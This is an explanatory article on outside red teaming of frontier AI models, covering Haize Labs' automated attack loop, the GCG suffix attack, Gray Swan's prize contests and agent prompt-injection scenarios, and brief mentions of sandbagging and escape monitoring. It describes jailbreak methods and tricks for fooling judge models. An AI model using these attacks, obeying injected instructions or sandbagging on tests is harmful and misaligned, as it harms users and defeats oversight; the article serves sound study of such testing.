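# Commercial red teaming and third-party testing at frontier AI companies, including Haize Labs

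## What outside testing of AI models is and who does it

In outside testing, people outside the developer's staff attack, measure or inspect an AI model, often in the weeks before its release. The developers here are frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies also test their own models. They usually report the results in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes its tests and its protections against misuse.

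Outside testing of AI models is a recent practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's work with outside evaluators to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. The workforce is also small, with probably a few hundred dedicated safety-evaluation staff at non-profits and government institutes, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). That paper argues for much deeper outside scrutiny, and several of its authors work for evaluation organisations, so its criticisms of current practice come from people who know the field well but have a stake in it.

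### Four activities under one name

People often call all of this work "red teaming". Strictly, red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find failures before real attackers or users do. The looser use covers four activities:

- A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's computers, networks or applications.
- An attack on safeguards tries to defeat the refusal training, filters and monitoring that should stop people from misusing a model.
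- A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology.
- An audit checks a developer's conduct or claims against a stated standard and ends in a formal conclusion.

A hypothetical release shows how much they differ. Suppose a company is about to launch Tern, an assistant that answers questions, browses the web and runs code. The company has trained Tern to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a filter screens what users type.

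Penetration testers would test the company's security rather than Tern itself. They would try to break into staff accounts, cloud servers, and the store that holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run Tern without the filter. Brundage and colleagues describe penetration testing as mature and widely adopted, along with formal security checks such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. They consider outside checks on threats specific to AI, such as the theft of weights, far less developed. If the testers failed to get in, Tern's customers would have some reason to trust the company with their data, but they would not know whether Tern would explain how to culture a pathogen to a user who kept asking.

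People who attack safeguards have roughly the same access as a customer. They look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. One method is a long conversation that gradually wears down the model's refusals. Another is writing a chemical compound in an unusual notation that the filter does not recognise. Because Tern browses the web, they would also try prompt injection, hiding instructions in a page so that Tern acts against its user's wishes. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour.

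A low rate is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because it depends on the attackers' skill, and the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. This kind of test also usually covers only single conversations. Brundage and colleagues point out that few outside tests cover an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts, although both criminals and researchers have done this.

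Capability evaluators test how much Tern could help someone if no safeguards stopped them. They need a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a model that declines to write an exploit is able to write one. The evaluators might use capture-the-flag tests, hacking exercises in which the attacker must find hidden data in a simulated target, or they might bring in specialists. OpenAI had biology experts try their own scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and judge how much the answers would help a novice. The company calls this "expert probing" and reserves the term "red teaming" for stress tests of safeguards.

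Capability scores do not show whether the public could get past a model's filter to use the ability. A capture-the-flag test may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real intrusions. A model may also do worse on purpose when it detects a test, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Judging a model's risk takes both kinds of test. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities first and their protections second. A jailbreak that extracts virology advice from Tern is an embarrassment if the model knows little virology, but it might be a reason to postpone the launch if Tern could guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

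Finally, Tern's auditor would read records and interview staff to find out whether the company ran the tests it promised in its safety policy, whether the filter described in the system card runs in the product customers use, and who approved the release and on what evidence. An auditor can do this well without finding any new jailbreaks, and a company with an undemanding policy can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues warn that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, and that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days if the developer changes the model. In January 2026, they knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of an AI company's internal processes or attitude to risk.

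### First, second and third parties

Tests also differ in the tester's relation to the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the terms auditors use for this. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. A second-party audit is done by the other party to a contract, typically a customer checking that a supplier has kept to the terms, or by someone that customer hires. Third-party auditors are ostensibly independent and usually work to standards set in advance.

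Writers on AI have changed the meaning of "second party." *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum from in-house testing (first party) through contracted testing (second party) to independent testing (third party). The following sections also use "second-party tester" to mean a contractor working for the developer.

Most paid vendors belong in that middle position, however they describe themselves. The developer chooses the vendor, decides which model it sees and for how long, pays it, and can hire a different one next time. OpenAI states that it never makes payment depend on a test's result, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but the hope of another contract remains. In OpenAI's agreements, the outside assessor is called "Supplier" and needs the company's approval before publishing.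 Raji and colleagues observed that some people would call a consultant hired by the company a third party, but that the payment may disqualify the work as external oversight.

Companies and their critics use the term "third party" differently. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored developers on what they disclose, reserved it for bodies "significantly or fully independent of the developer". The Frontier Model Forum also applies it to outside experts who supplement a developer's own testing team, and says some third-party assessments may involve the developer's own employees, provided they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. A reader who sees "independent third-party testing" in a system card therefore has to find out how the testers were related to the developer.

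A non-profit that takes no fee from a developer still needs the developer to grant it access, and it may soften its criticism to keep that access for the next model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but investors accept those auditors as third parties because the law requires the audit, a profession sets the method, and a regulator can punish bad audits. AI testing mostly lacks these safeguards.

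Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a fuller test of independence with three conditions. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing and funding. They must also have the means to run and repeat their tests, and be able to sustain their work over time. An evaluator can meet one condition and fail another, for example by publishing freely while relying on computing credits that a company could withdraw.

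### The kinds of tester

Five kinds of outsider do most of this work.

| Tester | Who pays | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors, such as Haize Labs, Gray Swan and Irregular | The developer | Jailbreaks or capability results, sent to the developer; sometimes a summary in the system card |
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio | Philanthropists, developers, or both | Capability evaluations and reviews of the developer's own methods; some public reports |
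| Government institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the US CAISI | Taxpayers | Tests before and after release, with limited public reporting |
| Bounty hunters | The developer, for each flaw it accepts | Reports of single flaws within the programme's rules |
| Auditors | Usually the company under audit | A formal conclusion on whether the company meets a stated standard |

The non-profits have the least settled income. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credit towards using its models, but some decline it on principle. The alternative is charity, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls unpredictable and insufficient. The article proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead. This would make each tester less dependent on the company it tests, though the money would still come from the industry.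 There is little evidence on which payment model yields the most honest results. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend one, but cite a rare study of the question, an experiment with auditors of polluting firms in India.

Among outside testers, government institutes come closest to being financially independent of developers. The UK's AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by early 2026. It chooses its own subjects, which include chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on individuals and society, and AI systems that act on their own. But government institutes still depend largely on developers' consent to test unreleased models.

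Bounty hunters are freelancers who work for a standing reward. They choose when and how to attack, but the company decides which findings qualify, and Longpre and colleagues found that harmful content and misuse often do not. Auditors of AI safety, as opposed to computer security, were still scarce in 2026, though an Illinois law will require large developers to hire them from 2028. Vendors may want to enter that market as it grows. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records the objection that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it has sold services.

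### The case for outsiders and the case for in-house teams

Outside testers can check a developer's conclusions using different methods, which makes those conclusions stronger when the results agree. METR, for example, built its own tasks for testing how well a model can do AI research without human help, and Apollo Research specialises in catching models that deceive their overseers. Outsiders also guard against what OpenAI calls "self-confirmation". Staff who have worked on a model for months may stop imagining certain failures, and a launch date puts pressure on a safety team to narrow its questions or approve early. The public also has little reason to believe a company's assessment of its own models. There is some evidence of practical benefit. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release,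 though the companies' own testers might have found the same problems. Outsiders' fresh perspective has limits, however. Kalkar and colleagues note that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' staff, and that the two groups share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Public trust also depends on what companies disclose, and as of January 2026, Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testing without naming the testers.

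In-house teams know how the developer trained the model, can inspect its internal workings, and can test a new version as soon as it exists. Outsiders rarely get more than a few weeks, sometimes get only days, and often can only send prompts and read replies. In-house testing also reduces the risk of leaks, since every extra person who handles a helpful-only model or the details of a biological threat could leak them. Some tests also require infrastructure that few outsiders have. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI judged that few groups outside the major companies had the equipment or skill to repeat this, so it asked outsiders to criticise the method and changed the final procedure in response. Outsiders would need a great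 deal of money to match this infrastructure, but the gaps in access and speed are easier to close because the developer decides what outsiders may see and when they may start. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, which would remove much of the difference if the companies keep the promise.

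## Haize Labs: automated red teaming sold to AI companies

Haize Labs was a New York start-up that sold automated red teaming: software that writes thousands of attacks on an AI model, sends them, and picks out the replies that break the rules. Its clients included AI developers and, increasingly, ordinary businesses. On 17 September 2026, Beacon Software, a Toronto company that buys and runs small software firms, announced that it had bought Haize. The start-up had gone from first product to in-house research group in at most about three years.

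### Founding, funding and products

Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li founded the company, but published accounts disagree on the year. Two profiles titled *Haize Labs*, one from the conference organiser AI Engineer and one from Soma Capital, an investor in the company, give 2023. Dina (2026) writes in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* that Tang started it in 2024. The oldest post on the Haize Labs blog dates from 10 January 2024, so the founders may have begun work in late 2023 and opened for business a few weeks later.

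Haize's funding is better documented than its valuation. According to the trade site DevCuration, Haize stated in its recruiting materials that it had raised a $12.5 million seed round led by General Catalyst, a large American venture investor. DevCuration's article appears on the job site Simplify's company page, *Haize Labs*, which dates the round to August 2024. In September 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported a valuation of $100 million. Marketing posts have since repeated the figure, including one by the software company WorkOS, summarised in Plushcap's *Haize Labs*. DevCuration looked for a primary source for the valuation and found none, so the figure remains an unconfirmed press report.

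Haize's products shifted from attacking models towards general quality control. In 2024 it offered the Haizing Suite, for red teaming, and Sphynx, which searched for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. By May 2025 Haize Labs (2025) was advertising four connected tools: Judge, which scored a system's outputs; Haize, which attacked the system; Monitor, which tracked it in use; and Robustify, which helped to repair it. By September 2026, AI Engineer's profile described Haize as building AI agents for large businesses, with adversarial testing as one component of a "Reliability Harness".

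The likely reason is the size of the market. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they have their own red teams, while thousands of businesses put those models into products and have nobody to test them.

### The attack loop

Haize Labs' *How does automated red teaming work?* describes the company's method as a search. Some of the texts a person could type make the model misbehave, and the software has to find them without trying every possible text. Tern, the hypothetical assistant from the previous section, can illustrate how such a search works.

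1. **Define the forbidden behaviour.** Tern's developer and the vendor agree on a test such as "Tern writes an email that impersonates a named bank and asks for a password". The wording has to be narrow enough for two readers to agree on whether a reply fits it.
2. **Generate inputs.** A second language model, the attacker, writes 50 requests for such an email. They differ in tone, pretext and format.
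3. **Score the replies.** Tern answers all 50. A third model, the judge, reads each answer and gives it a mark from 0, a clean refusal, to 10, a finished phishing email.
4. **Search for better inputs.** The software keeps the five requests with the highest marks, shows them to the attacker model along with their scores, and asks for 50 new variations. It repeats the cycle until a reply passes a set mark or the budget runs out.

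The marks between 0 and 10 are the most useful because they guide the software's search. Suppose that one request gets a flat refusal and another gets a generic email that doesn't name a bank. Both have failed, but the second is closer, and a mark of 4 lets the software build on it. If the judge could only answer yes or no, the software would have to keep trying requests without guidance until one succeeded.

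In October 2024 Haize extended the idea to whole conversations with a tool called Cascade. Haize reasoned that people increasingly use AI systems in long sessions, such as a programmer working through a feature over many exchanges, so single-message tests miss a growing part of actual use. A month earlier it had published work with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, in which the testers looked for bad behaviour by altering a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. That kind of test requires access to the model's internals, whereas the loop above requires only the access a customer has.

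Automation makes attacks easy to repeat. If Tern's developer adjusts the filter on Monday, the vendor can run the same 10,000 attacks on Tuesday and see what changed. Human attackers can't do that, but they may think of approaches that no attacker model would write. Contests such as those run by the vendor Gray Swan pay them to find such approaches.

A developer can also build this loop itself and supply the attacker model. Simplify's profile lists this among the risks to Haize's business and estimates, without supporting analysis, that OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs, an Israeli model developer, could build similar safeguards in-house within a year. Still, a vendor can mainly offer such clients attacks that their own staff haven't already seen and trained against.

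### Gradient-based search

The best-known automated attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), came from academic researchers before Haize sold anything. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG adds a suffix to a forbidden request. The suffix is a string of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The attacker chooses an opening line in which the model agrees to help, and the program searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to start its reply with that line. The method relies on a model's tendency to keep complying once it has begun to agree.

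Written out, the program minimises a loss:

$$L(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p\,(t_j \mid r, s, t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

Here *r* is the request, *s* is the suffix, and *t*₁ to *t*ₕ are the *H* tokens of the target opening. Each *p* is the probability the model assigns to the next target token, given everything before it. The loss is about 9.2 if the model would produce the whole opening once in 10,000 tries, and about 0.7 if it would produce it half the time. The program can change only the suffix.

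A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 640,000 single-token swaps, and testing them all would take far too long because each test requires running the model. GCG instead uses the gradient of the loss, which anyone with the model's weights can compute, to estimate roughly how much each swap would lower the loss, for all the swaps at once. It shortlists the most promising tokens at every position in the suffix, runs the model on a sample of swaps from the shortlists to get their true loss, keeps the best, and repeats the process. An older method, AutoPrompt, picked one position in advance and tested replacements only there. Zou and colleagues call the difference "seemingly minor", but it lets GCG compare swaps across the whole suffix in every round.

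The search takes a lot of computing time because one attack can require hundreds of rounds. In a post of 28 March 2024, Haize called this inefficiency a common complaint and presented a faster variant, ACG. Haize reported a 38-fold speed-up in the post's title. In general, a search like this can save time by swapping several tokens per round, testing fewer candidates, or stopping as soon as the target opening appears. Any of these shortcuts may also make the attack succeed less often on well-defended models, so a speed-up is hard to interpret without the success rate and the name of the model under attack. Other researchers have also published faster versions, including Faster-GCG and skip-gradient GCG.

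GCG was an incomplete method for testing commercial models because it needs the weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret for their main products. An outsider must either get special access or develop the suffix on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Haize noted that the original attack worked convincingly on Vicuna, an open model, but only partly on Meta's Llama 2, and that some suffixes also worked on closed models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the method on newer open models and found that its success rate fell as the models got larger.

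Haize had doubts about this style of attack. In February 2024 it released a public ranking of models by their resistance to attack, which the model-sharing platform Hugging Face presented in *Introducing the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard*. Haize said that many automated attacks in the research literature were contrived, unlikely in real use, and easy to stop with a simple filter. Six months later it published bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model an invented code during the conversation. Haize argued that more powerful models have weaknesses that small ones lack, the opposite of the GCG trend. A vendor that relied on either attack alone would therefore mislead its client about whether safety improves as models grow.

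### When the judge is wrong

Every number the loop produces depends on the judge, and early judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Under that rule, nonsense counts as a success, while a complete set of harmful instructions counts as a failure if it mentions that the activity is "illegal", because that word was on the list. The 2025 re-test of GCG found that simple text matching greatly overstated the attack's success compared with a language model that judged the replies by their meaning.

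A language model makes a better judge, but its errors can still outnumber the real successes when those are rare. Suppose a vendor sends Tern 1,000 attacks and 20 of them work. The judge flags 90% of the harmful replies but also 5% of the harmless ones. The developer then improves the filter so that only 10 attacks work, and the vendor repeats the test.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
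| Attacks that really worked | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful replies the judge caught | 18 | 9 |
| Harmless replies the judge flagged | 49 | about 50 |
| Reported attack success rate | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| True attack success rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The reported rate is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies are harmless. The filter halved the true rate, but the reported rate barely changed, so a developer that trusted these figures might drop a good filter. A judge that is too lenient lets a developer believe that a weak filter works.

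Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Many tests count a behaviour as "broken" if any one of a series of attempts succeeds. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 50 attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92% if the errors are independent. Tern would then appear to fail on nearly every behaviour even if no attack worked. Promptfoo, another company that makes red-teaming tools, advises readers of an attack success rate to ask how many attempts the testers allowed per target, whether the prompts were clear violations, which model judged the replies, and what mistakes that model tended to make.

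The search can also exploit the judge's errors. The software keeps whatever scores highest, and a harmless reply that the judge mistakes for a harmful one scores just as well. If the judge gives high marks to any long, confident answer, the later rounds will fill with them. Spot checks on the first round would not reveal this, so a careful vendor has people read the top-scoring replies at the end.

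Haize published work on this problem. *Verdict* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) starts from the premise that standard judge models have many reliability problems, and offers an open-source library for building better ones. A user builds a judge from several steps instead of asking one model for one opinion. One model might give a verdict and its reasons, a second check those reasons, and a third argue the opposing side, before the software combines the results. Kalra and Tang report that such judges matched or came close to the best published results in tasks including content moderation, fact-checking and hallucination detection, and beat much larger models trained specifically for judging. Both worked for Haize, which sold a product called Judge, so these are a vendor's results for its own method.

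A majority vote is the simplest way to combine judges, and it shows why combining them can help. If three judges each have the error rates from the example and make their mistakes independently, the majority wrongly flags only about 0.7% of harmless replies and catches about 97% of harmful ones. The reported rate for Tern before the fix would be about 2.7%, much closer to the true 2%. But three copies of the same model, or three models trained on similar data, tend to make the same mistakes, in which case the vote adds cost and improves accuracy very little. Good scores on moderation or fact-checking also don't show how well a judge would perform against software that searches for its errors.

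### What is known about its customers

Haize's client list is long, but most of the evidence for it ultimately comes from Haize. Tang named Anthropic as a customer. *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Scott, 2026) reported that Haize had helped Air Canada, Anthropic, Deloitte, Epic Games and OpenAI test and improve their AI. According to DevCuration, the business magazine Fast Company named OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs as clients. The WorkOS post also names OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is promotional and adds no evidence.

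Acknowledgements from the AI companies themselves are stronger evidence. When Anthropic announced its constitutional classifiers in early 2025, it thanked Haize for red-teaming prototypes. The classifiers are filters that screen what users send to a model and what it sends back, so Haize's credited work for Anthropic was on safeguards rather than capabilities. Anthropic also ran a bounty programme on these filters. OpenAI's system card for o1, a 2024 model, lists Haize among the company's outside red-teaming organisations.

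No public document shows the scope of either contract, what the companies paid, how long Haize had, or whether it had access that customers lacked. None gives an attack success rate for this work, lists the flaws Haize found, or identifies which ones the developers fixed. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Haize found serious problems that the in-house teams had missed or only confirmed what they already knew.

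Haize's work with AI21 Labs is the most open example. In December 2024 the two companies announced that they had used Haize's automated red teaming to bring Jamba, AI21's language model, into line with a written code of conduct for business AI, and they released a report on the work. A written code gives the judge a definite standard to apply and lets readers compare the test with the rule. But both companies were promoting a product, and Haize described itself in its announcement as "a leader in AI safety and alignment". AI21 could be open because the story reflected well on it, whereas a vendor's client has much less reason to publish a test that went badly.

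### The sale to Beacon

Beacon buys small software companies that serve particular trades, keeps them, and adds AI to their products. By September 2026 it owned 45, with more than 22,000 businesses and institutions as customers, "from campgrounds to construction companies". Neither company disclosed what Beacon paid for Haize. General Catalyst, which led Haize's seed round, also co-led Beacon's $225 million round in June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Beacon raises $225M to acquire and optimize software companies*, 2026). A shared investor can make a deal easier to arrange, but there is no public account of how this one came about.

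Haize's staff became Beacon's Applied AI Research Group. Tang is now Beacon's vice president of AI research and runs the AI system its companies share, and his co-founder Steve Li moved with him. Beacon Software's *Beacon übernimmt Haize Labs, um KI für die Realwirtschaft voranzutreiben*, the German text of its announcement, lists four tasks for the group: build AI infrastructure that all 45 companies can reuse, turn each trade's expertise into tests of answer quality, test and monitor AI agents before and after release, and develop new AI products. Red teaming continues under the third task, but it is now done on Beacon's own software.

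Tang had already done similar work. According to DevCuration, he helped TrueBallot, an election-services company owned by Beacon, move its systems to the cloud and improve how it counts ballots. A wrong answer from an AI agent there could affect a union election, so testing the agent matters, but such testing has little to do with whether a frontier model will help someone make a weapon.

It is unclear whether any work for AI developers continues. Beacon did not mention outside clients among the group's tasks, and Simplify's profile notes that Beacon gave no plan for Haize's existing customers. Dina writes of the company's work with frontier developers in the past tense. Tang explained the sale by saying that the largest companies "will have no shortage of AI" and that smaller businesses are the harder problem. It seems likely that the frontier work has ended or will end as contracts run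 out.

### Promptfoo and other purchases

Six months before the Haize sale, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes a widely used open-source tool for testing AI applications. OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 9 March in *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo*. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo had founded Promptfoo in 2024, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*. OpenAI claimed that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used Promptfoo's products. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that want AI agents to do office work, so that customers could check their agents there for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks.

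OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo turned an outside supplier of tests into a team within a model developer. OpenAI did not say that Promptfoo had tested its models, so the deal did not necessarily remove a check on OpenAI. The change is clearest for Promptfoo's other users. A bank comparing an OpenAI model with a Google model, for example, would once have relied on a company with no stake in the result, but OpenAI now owns the tool. Sacra's analyst note *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that businesses using only OpenAI's products may be content with the built-in tests, while those using several suppliers will often want a vendor with no reason to favour one of them. The note offers no evidence that customers have left.

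Security companies and makers of AI applications have also bought testers. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. DevCuration reported that Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI. Kovacs, discussing the Promptfoo deal in SecurityWeek, reported that the security industry had 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. These numbers are still small, but there are few independent vendors of AI tests to begin with.

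The effect of a sale on a tester's independence depends on the buyer. Haize's new owner, Beacon, creates no obvious conflict of interest, because it does not train frontier models and would gain nothing by overstating a model's safety. But the sale reduces capacity for third-party testing, because a team with experience of attacking Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards now has other work to do. Promptfoo's tool remains available, but its staff now work for OpenAI, so their tests of OpenAI models are first-party. A security company such as Cisco is an intermediate case, because it can keep testing everyone's models but also sells the filters that customers may buy after a bad result.

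Open-source code helps preserve continuity. OpenAI promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source project, and if it stopped, other programmers could copy and maintain the existing code. They could do the same with Haize's Verdict library. Neither library contains the private part of a vendor's work, which includes the attacks that succeeded against a particular client, the instructions the judge followed, and the staff's memory of what they tried and abandoned.

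A developer needs that private record to compare one model with the next. If Haize had tested Tern in the spring and a new vendor tested Tern's successor in the autumn, a fall in the attack success rate from 6% to 3% might mean that the safeguards had improved, or just that the new vendor had weaker attacks or a stricter judge. The developer could find out by running the old attacks on the new model and having the same judge score both models' replies, if its contract had required Haize to hand over the attacks, the judge's instructions and the full transcripts.

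## Gray Swan: prize contests and paid human attackers

Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, has built its business on a private record of successful attacks on AI models. It collects the attacks through contests that pay people to write them, then uses them to train software that it sells to AI companies. This software can start from attacks that have already worked for people, whereas Haize relied on automated search to invent its attacks.

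Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, two Carnegie Mellon professors, founded Gray Swan in 2023, the year they co-wrote the paper that introduced GCG. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, OpenAI became the company's first customer less than a month after the launch and used its tools to attack the o1 models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance are also customers. Gray Swan gets most of its revenue from the AI developers it tests. It also has about 20 large business customers, and it recently raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million.

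### How the Arena works

The contests run on a website called the Arena. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* puts its community at more than 23,000 red teamers, while Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, gives about 15,000, based on participation in the Arena's Discord chat server. Far fewer people enter any one contest. Gray Swan counted 631 participants in the first, held in September and October 2024.

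Entrants need no formal qualifications. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, told Forbes that he began because he enjoyed watching models fail. He earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year. But Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.

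The organisers set a target by building a small simulated workplace and writing down what counts as a break. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on Gray Swan's largest contest of that year, describes several. One is a medical clerk, an AI agent that can look up the records of 100 patients. It is told to open only the current user's record, and the contestant has to make it reveal another patient's. Another is a calendar assistant searching for local events. The contestant can write only the description of one event, and must use it to make the assistant delete all the user's appointments for 2025.

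When a break is an action, a short program checks whether the agent used the forbidden tool in the forbidden way. Three language models judge breaks in the agent's writing by reading the conversation and taking a majority vote. Contestants in the 2025 contest could appeal a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK's AI Security Institute. The US institute joined as a co-judge in April (Gray Swan, 2025). The government judges partly protected the results from Gray Swan's interest in pleasing its customers, but they saw only appealed cases.

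Contestants also learned to trick the judges. One agent was instructed not to write French. A contestant asked it to repeat "week-end", a word that French borrowed from English, 100 times, and the automated judge accepted the result as a break. In another case, a break required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin. The contestant convinced it that the insulin was ten times stronger than usual, so a price ten times higher seemed fair. The judge counted a break even though the agent had not knowingly overcharged. Contestants have no reason to appeal against wrong decisions in their favour, so these errors are less likely to reach a human judge.

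The 2025 contest had a prize pool of $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, which is very cheap for a developer that wants many examples. It rewarded the total number of breaks, speed, and being the first to break a target. Prizes for quantity encourage contestants to reuse one good trick on every target, while first-break prizes encourage them to look for new ones.

AI companies can also pay for private contests. Kahn reports that these sometimes use models without safeguards, and that Gray Swan vets the participants and makes them sign non-disclosure agreements. Models in the public Arena always have their safeguards on.

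### From contest entries to Shade and Cygnal

The Arena is not Gray Swan's main product. Forbes reports that the company uses data from the Arena to train Shade, an AI agent that continuously attacks a customer's system, and Cygnal, a filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs and can block the model's access to tools.

Each contest entry records the target, the attacker's text, the agent's response and the judge's verdict. An attacker model can learn to imitate the texts that worked, and a filter can learn to block them if its training also includes enough ordinary requests to keep it from blocking everything. Any mistakes by the judges carry over into both products. If the "week-end" trick stayed in the data, for instance, Shade could learn to fool judges as well as models.

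Snowflake, a data company that has invested in Gray Swan, uses Shade to test its own AI agents. In one scenario, Shade looks for instructions hidden on an outside website that would make an agent email confidential earnings data to an attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of frontier models have also used Shade.

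Like Cisco, Gray Swan sells tests and filters, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. People usually worry that vendors will report too few.

### The 2025 agent contest

The contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants got every model to commit every type of violation at least once. Anthropic's models resisted best.

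*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports average success rates of 27.1% for indirect prompt injections and 5.7% for direct attacks. Agents often trusted text from a tool or document, which an outsider might have written, more than text from the user.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attack per scenario produced violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. Because these attacks had already worked at least once, the results show how quickly someone could succeed with a good collection of old attacks, not how an ordinary attacker would do on a first try.

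Attacks transferred unevenly between models. Those that beat the more robust models tended to work on less robust ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One template, reused with only the harmful task changed, produced violations in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024. More capable models were not consistently harder to break.

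### Later contests

A later three-week contest tested only indirect prompt injection and added the requirement that the agent usually had to hide the attack from its user. An agent might, for example, mark an urgent email as read and then give a normal-looking summary of the inbox. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

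Attacks that beat a robust model again transferred to weaker ones far more often than the reverse. Gray Swan took the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A developer with a robust model therefore learns little from attacks collected on weak ones, and has to pay people to attack its own. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was inside a simulation and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

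Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, helped write the paper, as did staff from the British and American government institutes. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and the two institutes received data from the contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the American institute helped design the analysis and plans to use the data to improve its own tests. Public bodies can therefore check the results, which they can rarely do with a vendor's private work.

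On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest prize pool so far, $300,000. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest. It again covered indirect prompt injection and added new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn reports that a human had to direct each AI agent under test, and that Gray Swan would bar anyone who ignored an agent doing things it shouldn't. The company also tries to break out of its own simulated environments before a contest and monitors the agents for signs of escape.

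### The arithmetic of attack success rates

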